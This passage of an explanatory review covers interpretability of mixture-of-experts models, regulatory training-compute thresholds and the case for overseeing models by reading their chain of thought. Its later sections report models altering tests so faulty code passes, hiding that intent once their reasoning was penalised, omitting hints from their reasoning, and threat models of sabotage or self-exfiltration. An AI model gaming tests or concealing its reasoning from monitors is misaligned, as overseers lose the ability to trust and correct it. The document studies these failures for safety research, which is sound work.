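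The paper's own method also estimates the effect of later switches. Across 158 questions, it cut the error by 60–63% on Qwen and 22–47% on Gemma, depending on the benchmark. It currently takes more computation than running the altered model, so it does not yet offer the reduction in computation that makes gradient methods attractive.

### Less superposition in a toy model

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested Elhage and colleagues' expectation with a mixture-of-experts version of their toy network. The original network compresses a list of features and is trained to rebuild it. In the new version, a router picks which experts do the compressing.

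In the main comparison, every network had 20 numbers in which to store 100 features. The dense network could use all 20 for any input. The others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The researchers measured features per dimension, where a value above one indicates superposition. The value was highest for the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose.

The proposed explanation is that any feature in a dense network can interfere with any other, while features that a router sends to different experts cannot interfere with each other. Each expert therefore has fewer features to keep apart and less reason to overlap them.

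The dense network still rebuilt its input more accurately no matter how rarely the features were active, but the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean having little superposition. A network can meet that definition even if each neuron responds to several features, because the features may be at right angles without lining up with the neurons. Their networks had no attention and did not predict text, and the features were independent of one another, which is rarely true of language. They are uncertain whether the result carries over to real models.

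### Cleaner neurons in real models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in six dense and six mixture-of-experts language models. They chose 58 concepts, such as verbs, function calls in code and the denominators of fractions, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept using 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron is probably dedicated to it.

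On mixture-of-experts models, the classifiers often did nearly as well with one neuron as with any larger number, but on dense models they struggled with just one. They did better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about a billion active parameters, than on the dense OLMo-7B, which has roughly the same total number of parameters, so extra capacity alone does not explain the result. They did worse on Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

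The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert. This gave them 6,144 experts to choose from in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 36 feed-forward blocks in the dense Qwen3-4B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it. They acknowledge that the router had therefore already done some of the sorting, and it may have done most of it unless they rebalanced the remaining tokens. If 90% of an expert's tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that labelled every token as an example would score 0.95 out of 1.

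The study then proposed the whole expert as the unit to interpret. A language model read 20 passages in which an expert had a large effect on the residual stream and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. Another model used the description to distinguish 10 passages that strongly activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test. One expert in OLMoE closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the administrative geography of Iran.

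Herbst and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were predictive by writing new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the described expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select that expert for sentences written for other experts. The researchers do not claim that experts have only one role, and their study leaves out the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3.

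If whole experts could be understood this way, an audit would take much less work. Auditing Qwen3-30B-A3B would require 6,144 descriptions, compared with the 11.7 million live features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude.

### Experts with unrelated roles

Later work casts doubt on the idea that each expert has one subject. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, then grouped those features by meaning. If an expert had one subject, its features would all fall in the same group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, where random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert handled herbs and spices as well as instructions to a C compiler.

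It makes sense for a network to combine unrelated subjects in one expert, because subjects that rarely appear together can share it with little interference, just as rare features can share a neuron. The penalty for uneven use of experts may also contribute to this mixing, because it pushes the router to spread a single document's tokens over many experts.

Lasy and colleagues also retested the expert descriptions of Herbst and colleagues. The same procedure scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, but the tests differed. The original test used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering yes would score 0.67. In the new test only 15% of passages were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.26. The new test also included ordinary uses of an expert along with its strongest, which makes it more relevant to an auditor, who needs to know everything an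 expert does. Descriptions based on autoencoder features scored higher, at 0.49 and 0.60.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared which experts three models used for nine subject areas, from mathematics to law. On average, the sets of most-used experts for two subjects overlapped by about 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. This suggests that a core group of experts serves every subject. But the researchers normally recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each exam question. If the prompts ended the same way, the overlap would be high even if experts specialised earlier in the question.

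An expert that has several roles could still contain clean neurons, and the evidence against them is slight. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) takes a preliminary look at two recent Qwen models and suggests, based on a handful of examples inspected by hand, that features are combinations of a few neurons within one expert.

Another difficulty is that the layer adds all its experts' outputs into the same vector. Mankash and colleagues had a language model describe what each entry of that sum responded to, and scored how specific the descriptions were. Entries scored 0.27 in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and 0.38 in a dense model. Giving each expert its own entry to write to raised the score to 0.52, but the model's loss was 0.2 higher than that of the ordinary mixture-of-experts model. These models were tiny, so the result may not hold at larger sizes.

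### Reading the router

The router may be more informative than any single expert. Ye and colleagues recorded the highest-weighted expert at each of nine successive layers in gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that had followed the same path. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

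The router only multiplies its input x by a matrix, so Ye and colleagues could split x exactly into a part that affects the choice of expert and a part that cannot. When they grouped tokens by the part that the router uses, ten tokens in a group included 4.3 distinct tokens on average, usually with a similar function. The average was 1.1 when they grouped by the other part, so those groups were mostly repeats of a single token.

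Paths are a much finer unit than experts. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, too many to describe in advance. Paths may be more useful for explaining a particular answer than for listing everything a model can do.

A router might also help with monitoring, because its choices can be recorded and a dense model has no equivalent. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) reports that routing patterns indicate which stage a model's reasoning has reached. In two Qwen models, a simple linear method reconstructed a separate measure of the reasoning state from these patterns, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.86.

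### Depth, layers and experts

Overseers who read a model's chain of thought also want to know how much it can work out without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read. They compared the 91-billion-parameter design described above with Gemma 3 12B, a dense model about the size of the design's active part, and concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque serial depth than dense models.

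| | Mixture-of-experts design | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated depth | 4,096 | 11,268 |
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Depth per layer | 146 | 235 |

Much of the gap comes from the number of layers. With 48 layers of the same kind, the mixture-of-experts design would have a depth of about 7,000, which would close 41% of the gap. With 28 layers, Gemma would have a depth of about 6,600, which would close 65%.

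The experts are unlikely to account for much of the rest. They run in parallel, so adding more of them does not lengthen the chain of steps, and the router adds a few steps. In a hand calculation for Gemma 3 12B, the feed-forward block takes only 30 of about 180 steps in a layer. Even removing the block would not account for the difference between 235 and 146.

Normalisation, which rescales vectors to keep their size under control, is a more likely cause. Gemma 3 normalises at several extra points, which add about 50 steps per layer in the hand calculation, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their mixture-of-experts design "vanilla". They also calculated its depth for a text of 512 tokens and Gemma's for its maximum of about 128,000. But depth grows with the logarithm of length, so the longer text adds only about 200 steps over the whole model.

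A mixture-of-experts model would therefore have less depth mainly if its developers gave it fewer layers, which they don't have to do. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, as many as Gemma 3 12B and 12 more than the dense Qwen3-4B.

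## Oversight triggered by training compute, and the rise of inference-time compute

From 2023, governments and AI companies began to use the number of FLOP used in training to decide which models needed close scrutiny. A developer whose model passed a set threshold had to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or publish a safety plan. These rules depended on a forecast that a model's abilities would come mainly from computation done before its release. In late 2024, developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer, which moved part of that computation to the time of use.

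### Why regulators chose training compute

Scaling laws had tied training compute to loss, and models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also explain that training compute combines a model's size and its training data in one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily. Developers reserve chips before a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before it exists. A regulator that relied only on capability tests would have to wait for a finished model.

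Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely to determine which safety measures they needed.

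### The thresholds and their legal state

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
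| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | A fourfold increase in "effective compute" | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Revised in October 2024 |

The EU threshold is a tenth of the general thresholds in the US order and SB 53. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that legislators chose it to capture the most advanced models. The threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

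Crossing the EU's training-compute threshold creates a presumption that a model is among the most capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the legal criteria for doing so, which start with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute but also include benchmark results.

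The EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Anthropic instead used effective compute, which meant roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss. A developer that learned to train the same model with a quarter of the compute would therefore gain no exemption. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but added another, which required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The new trigger covered gains that a measure of pretraining could miss, and those gains had just become much larger.

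### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong US high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

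OpenAI also published two curves showing that o1's accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. Both curves were roughly straight on a logarithmic compute scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by about the same factor. Outsiders could not calculate that factor because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

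In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the answers grew longer during training. R1 roughly matched o1 on the same exam.

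Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training to turn V3 into R1 and R1-Zero took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the about 2.8 million used for V3.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a successor to o1. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. This difference is large, given that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lorica attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

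Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the effect across the industry. On three of four measures of capability, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in training.

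Longer reasoning does not account for all of this, because developers expanded reinforcement learning in the same months and Epoch AI could not separate the two. The three measures that accelerated also mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that most of the recent gains came from using ever more computation per answer.

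### How much use can replace how much training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) estimates the exchange rate between training compute and inference-time compute. Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and varied both their training and how much they searched before each move. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play.

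Suppose the same rate held for language models. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ if it used 15 times as much compute on each answer. If the larger model used 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, the smaller one would use 3 × 10¹⁵. The smaller model would save 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training and use an extra 2.8 × 10¹⁵ on each answer, so its total compute would stay lower until it had given about 29 billion answers.

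A company with a very popular chatbot could reach that number and might prefer the larger training run. Someone who needs a thousand answers to difficult questions would pay almost nothing extra by comparison. Replacing training compute with inference compute is therefore most attractive for a small number of valuable or dangerous tasks, which are also the tasks that concern safety regulators most.

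In language models, how well inference-time compute substitutes for training compute depends on the problem, and a model that lacks the necessary knowledge cannot always make up for it by reasoning longer. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra inference-time compute could let a small model outperform one 14 times as large, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pretraining worked better.

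### A model just under the line

A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. After release, it gives a billion answers, each using 100,000 tokens, mostly for reasoning.

- Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- One answer: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- A billion answers: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The training run stays just under the EU threshold. Generating the answers takes more than twice as much computation as training, but this does not count toward the threshold. The estimate for the answers is also too low, because the rule used to calculate it leaves out the extra computation that attention requires on long texts. If the model's vectors were 10,000 numbers wide, attention would add about 80% to that estimate.

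The total for a billion answers is a better measure of the model's popularity than of its abilities. More computation per problem makes a model more capable. If the developer raises the limit from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, each answer can take 100 times as much computation, but the regulatory figure remains 9 × 10²⁴.

The figure does change if the developer trains on the answers, because the Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. This model is 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold, which is enough to generate at most 50 million long answers. A developer would cross the threshold by generating that many and training on the best of them, but not by selling them to customers.

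This rule makes the EU count more robust than a count of pretraining alone. According to a comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, xAI's Grok 4 used nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, a regulator who counted only pretraining would have missed almost half the total. California's definition also includes reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model.

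The EU rule still has gaps. A developer that distils a large model into a smaller one, by training the smaller model to imitate the larger, may leave out the compute used to train the large model. It may also leave out compute spent on failed experiments and on training reward models. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for the model in this example could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

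### Whether the thresholds still make sense

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the main criticism in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord distinguished between computation that customers pay for when they use a model and computation that a developer uses to run models as part of training. Ord argued that rapid growth in the first kind would derail governance based on training-compute thresholds, because a model's abilities would depend on how much each user could spend. It would also make stolen model weights less valuable, because a thief would need a great deal of hardware to use them well.

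Ord was less sure about the effects of running models during training. This could revive progress in pretraining, or a developer could repeatedly let a model reason at length and then train it to reach the same answers faster. The second approach could allow a form of self-improvement inside a company before the public saw the model. The EU count would probably include most of this computation, but only if the developer reported it correctly.

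Efficiency gains and distillation also undermine the EU's training-compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on biological anchors implies that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in one year could be matched two years later with about 10²⁴. A fixed threshold would miss the later model even if nobody had ever trained a reasoning model.

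Heim and Koessler's defence still holds against much of this criticism, since a filter can be useful without being a good measure of capability. A developer that trains a model far above the threshold has to notify the Commission however the model reasons, so inference-time compute creates a gap mainly for models below the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 is an example. By its published size and training data, it fell well below the threshold, but it performed about as well on mathematics as OpenAI's best released model.

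Lawmakers expected the threshold to need revision, and Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for regulators to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve and to supplement it with benchmarks. The Commission has the power to do both, and in the meantime it can designate individual models. In 2025, the Commission described relying on training compute as the most suitable approach "at present".

Under California's SB 53, a company whose model passes 10²⁶ FLOP has heavier duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A revenue test does not depend on how the company divides compute between training and use, but it could miss a small company with a very capable model. SB 53 also applies the test only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so it still does not cover companies whose reasoning models are highly capable but were trained with less compute.

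### The pretraining slowdown and its reversal

The success of o1 coincided with reports that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Many people concluded that future progress would come mostly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

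For about a year this looked right, at least at OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published in November 2026, gives the losses (which it calls log-perplexity) of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better at predicting text. Of the models between those two, only GPT-4.5, a larger model, stood out.

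Then pretraining loss began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and estimated the date when the slope changed as part of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.76 for the model that began to produce its groundbreaking results in mathematics. At the new rate, a fall to 0.70 would take about five months.

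The slowdown at OpenAI was therefore real but temporary. People who treated it as a permanent limit wrongly assumed that the methods in use would stay the same, much as forecasters had when they extended the 2020 scaling law to much larger models.

The size of the change is less certain than its direction. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the figures would understate progress in the slow period and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

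General measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesized in a December 2026 research note that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If this is correct, a large improvement in pretraining need not produce an equally large improvement in a model that can already reason for a long time.

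gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the research that had built up in the meantime, and used computing capacity that was already available. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account the steep slope reflects a company catching up, and might not last.

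How OpenAI caught up matters for compute thresholds. A count of FLOP would have registered the change if it came mainly from larger training runs, but could have stayed almost the same if OpenAI had found better training methods. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the second possibility is serious. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

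METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. nostalgebraist suspects the cause was simpler and that Anthropic may have been going through the same change OpenAI had gone through a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This explanation would also weaken the case for training thresholds, though for the reason critics had given in 2025.

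### From counting compute to measuring loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss. No company would train a model past a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would account for better algorithms, unlike a limit on FLOP. It resembles the effective-compute trigger that Anthropic adopted in 2023. Overseers have another reason to track improvements in pretraining, which also affect how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

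Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly the same model. It would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

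Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress could continue under a cap on pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given pretraining loss rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (error range 35% to 75%). If the result applied to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could slow progress by about half at most.

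## The plan to oversee models by reading their chain of thought

The long reasoning that weakened training-compute thresholds also gave overseers much more to read. A model that writes 100,000 tokens before answering produces about as many words as a novel. If those words show how the model reached its decision, a person or another program can check them for bad intentions before the model acts.

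### A proposal from before reasoning models

Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing language models by reading their chain of thought in August 2022, two years before OpenAI announced o1. Researchers had recently found that models solved more logic and mathematics problems when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. Lanham's *Externalized reasoning oversight* described automated tools that would read these steps and block any action that rested on deception or on a plan to gain power.

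For the plan to work, researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning had produced the answer, models that passed those tests, and tools to oversee the reasoning. Lanham suggested that changing the architecture might help produce such models. A model with fewer layers can compute less in one forward pass, so it depends more on what it writes. Lanham hoped the writing would make up for the missing layers, because the models would be a real alternative only if they performed about as well as other developers' models.

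One reader's main worry was that AI had been moving towards systems trained end to end, whose intermediate steps nobody can read. The reader expected such systems to become dominant in the long run. Another reader pointed out that an AI could do enormous damage as a side effect of a large project without thinking about the people it harmed. An overseer would find nothing suspicious in the reasoning and would have to predict the consequences unaided. Lanham replied that the proposal dealt with reasoning people would disapprove of, and that many other failures would remain possible.

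Reasoning models eased the worry about performance, since writing out their reasoning made them perform better. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, called the chain of thought "a unique opportunity for monitoring models", provided that it was legible and reflected the model's actual thinking. OpenAI therefore decided not to train o1's reasoning to follow company policy or to please users. It also hid the raw reasoning from customers, partly because it had not trained the model to keep that reasoning acceptable, and partly for competitive advantage.

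### Why hard problems should leave a readable trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) made the fullest case for the plan. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and included Krakovna and Pachocki. Their argument has six steps.

1. In a transformer, information moves only upward through the layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above.
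2. This is why the number of layers limits how long a chain of computation can get without writing.
3. The only way back down is through a written token, which enters the bottom layer in the next forward pass.
4. A longer chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.
5. Models learn from human writing in pretraining, so by default they use words roughly as people do, and people can read the text.
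6. The most serious harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require long planning. Some of that planning would then appear in the text.

Repeated squaring is an example of a task with many steps in sequence. Starting from 3 and keeping only the last two digits each time, the first five results are 9, 81, 61, 21 and 41, and each depends on the one before. If every squaring takes at least one layer and the model uses no shortcut, a model with 48 layers can do at most 48 squarings in a forward pass. If it writes down each result, it can use all 48 layers again for the next one.

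*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a version of this claim. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it answers immediately. It cannot even determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. If it first writes T tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. In experiments, writing tokens first also greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially in models with few layers.

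The proof concerns problems that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. It does not establish how hard a problem a particular model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which matters more to an overseer. A model with 100 layers could do a good deal of planning in 100 steps.

Steps 1 to 4 depend on architecture, and they also hold for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts run in parallel. The last two steps depend on what models learn and on what dangerous actions require. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a model could in principle use words in ways nobody can decode. They also called it an open question whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI with important tasks.

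### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguished this claim of necessity from a weaker claim about propensity, that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity would apply to any transformer facing a hard enough task, whatever its goal, but the propensity may disappear if training changes or if a model has an incentive to conceal something.

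Many of the early successes of monitoring could have come either from tasks that required models to reason in writing or from the models' tendency to do so anyway. Models had written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "Let's sabotage" before manipulating data. "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" said it was unclear how much of this writing the tasks had required.

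A chain of thought that shows no sign of an action is good evidence that the model is not planning it if the action requires written reasoning, but very weak evidence if the model could have decided without writing. For instance, someone who uses a model to screen job applicants cannot rule out sex discrimination by reading its chain of thought, because the model can take an applicant's sex into account without a long calculation.

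### A forecast with its conditions attached

Many of the agendas discussed earlier left their architecture forecast unstated. Korbak and colleagues stated theirs, called the opportunity fragile in the paper's subtitle, and described how it might end:

- Reinforcement learning on a larger scale could pull the text away from readable English, because a reward for correct answers gives no credit for readability.
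- Developers could train the reasoning text directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and it might then reflect the model's decisions less accurately.
- Training a model's answers to look good could change its reasoning too, since the same parameters produce both.
- New architectures could let a model reason at length in its activations. Researchers had already experimented with such designs, and a model built that way might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

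The paper also warned that more advanced models might learn to conceal their reasoning.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called a move away from transformers probably the most worrying of these threats. Korbak also said that safety researchers had been lucky, because ten years earlier they had expected agents that reasoned in high-dimensional vector spaces, with goals and plans nobody could read. It was far from clear then that general-purpose AI would come from language instead. The failure of the 2016 forecast therefore made this plan possible, although it left side-effect penalties without a use in general-purpose AI.

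*Chain of Thought Monitorability* presented readable reasoning as an opportunity that was unlikely to last indefinitely. A post introducing the paper expressed hope that a longer period of readable reasoning would let researchers study capable models and practise safety techniques "at an easier difficulty". That work could remain useful after the reasoning became unreadable.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (2025) treats architecture as something developers choose. It recommends that companies measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It also recommends that a company considering an architecture without readable reasoning weigh the loss of monitoring and, if it releases the model, explain the decision in the safety documentation.

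In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It advises developers, other things being equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until interpretability can provide similar insight. It lists both transformers and mixture-of-experts models as architectures of this kind. But the Forum describes its recommendations as one consideration among many, which other concerns may override.

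*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes following such advice as a coordination problem. All developers might benefit if everyone kept readable reasoning, but any one of them could gain by switching to a design that performed as well at lower cost. The forecast therefore depended on commercial decisions as well as technical limits.

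Developers have published only partial measurements of chain-of-thought monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 audit, proposes four indicators for developers to disclose, covering the quality of the reasoning text and how well monitors work. It found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

### Cheating during training

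OpenAI had tested monitoring on a frontier reasoning model before the position paper appeared. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that the model sometimes cheated on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, for example by changing a test so that faulty code would pass. The intention to cheat often appeared in its chain of thought. A less capable language model that was given the chain of thought detected cheating more effectively than one that was given only the actions.

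Baker and colleagues then penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. This reduced the flagged reasoning and, at first, seemed to reduce the cheating. With further training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. The researchers advised developers not to train the chain of thought in this way.

This is good evidence for one of the position paper's conditions, because monitoring stopped working while the architecture stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about necessity, since changing a test so that it passes may take so little thought that the model never needed to write about it. The monitor also judged only the model's reasoning, and a developer who penalised the cheating itself, wherever it could be detected, might have got a different result.

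### The objection that the text is not the computation

The main objection to the 2022 plan is that a chain of thought can be fluent and plausible but wrong about how the model reached its answer. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* traces much of this objection to two papers from 2023. In one, Turpin and colleagues compared sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. The other, led by Lanham, studied how much the reasoning text affects the answer.

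Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models. Researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For worrying hints, such as one stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

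Reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out to save space. Reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems at first raised the share of hints that models mentioned, but the share levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow these hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time.

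*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without artificial hints. The rates were fairly low, but they could still matter for agents that work for a long time or for systems that generate many answers and select one.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticizes researchers for treating a model's chain of thought as an explanation of the model. It reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems present chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. If a doctor relies on the chain of thought to learn why a model recommended a treatment, and it omits a cause of the recommendation, the consequences could be serious.

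Korbak and colleagues accepted that a chain of thought is incomplete, and compared it with the activations of a single layer, which also show only part of a computation. A monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, so one revealing sentence may be enough even if the rest of the chain of thought is inaccurate. Anthropic conceded that its test questions did not require written reasoning, so its results mainly count against the claim that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

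### Tasks that cannot be done silently

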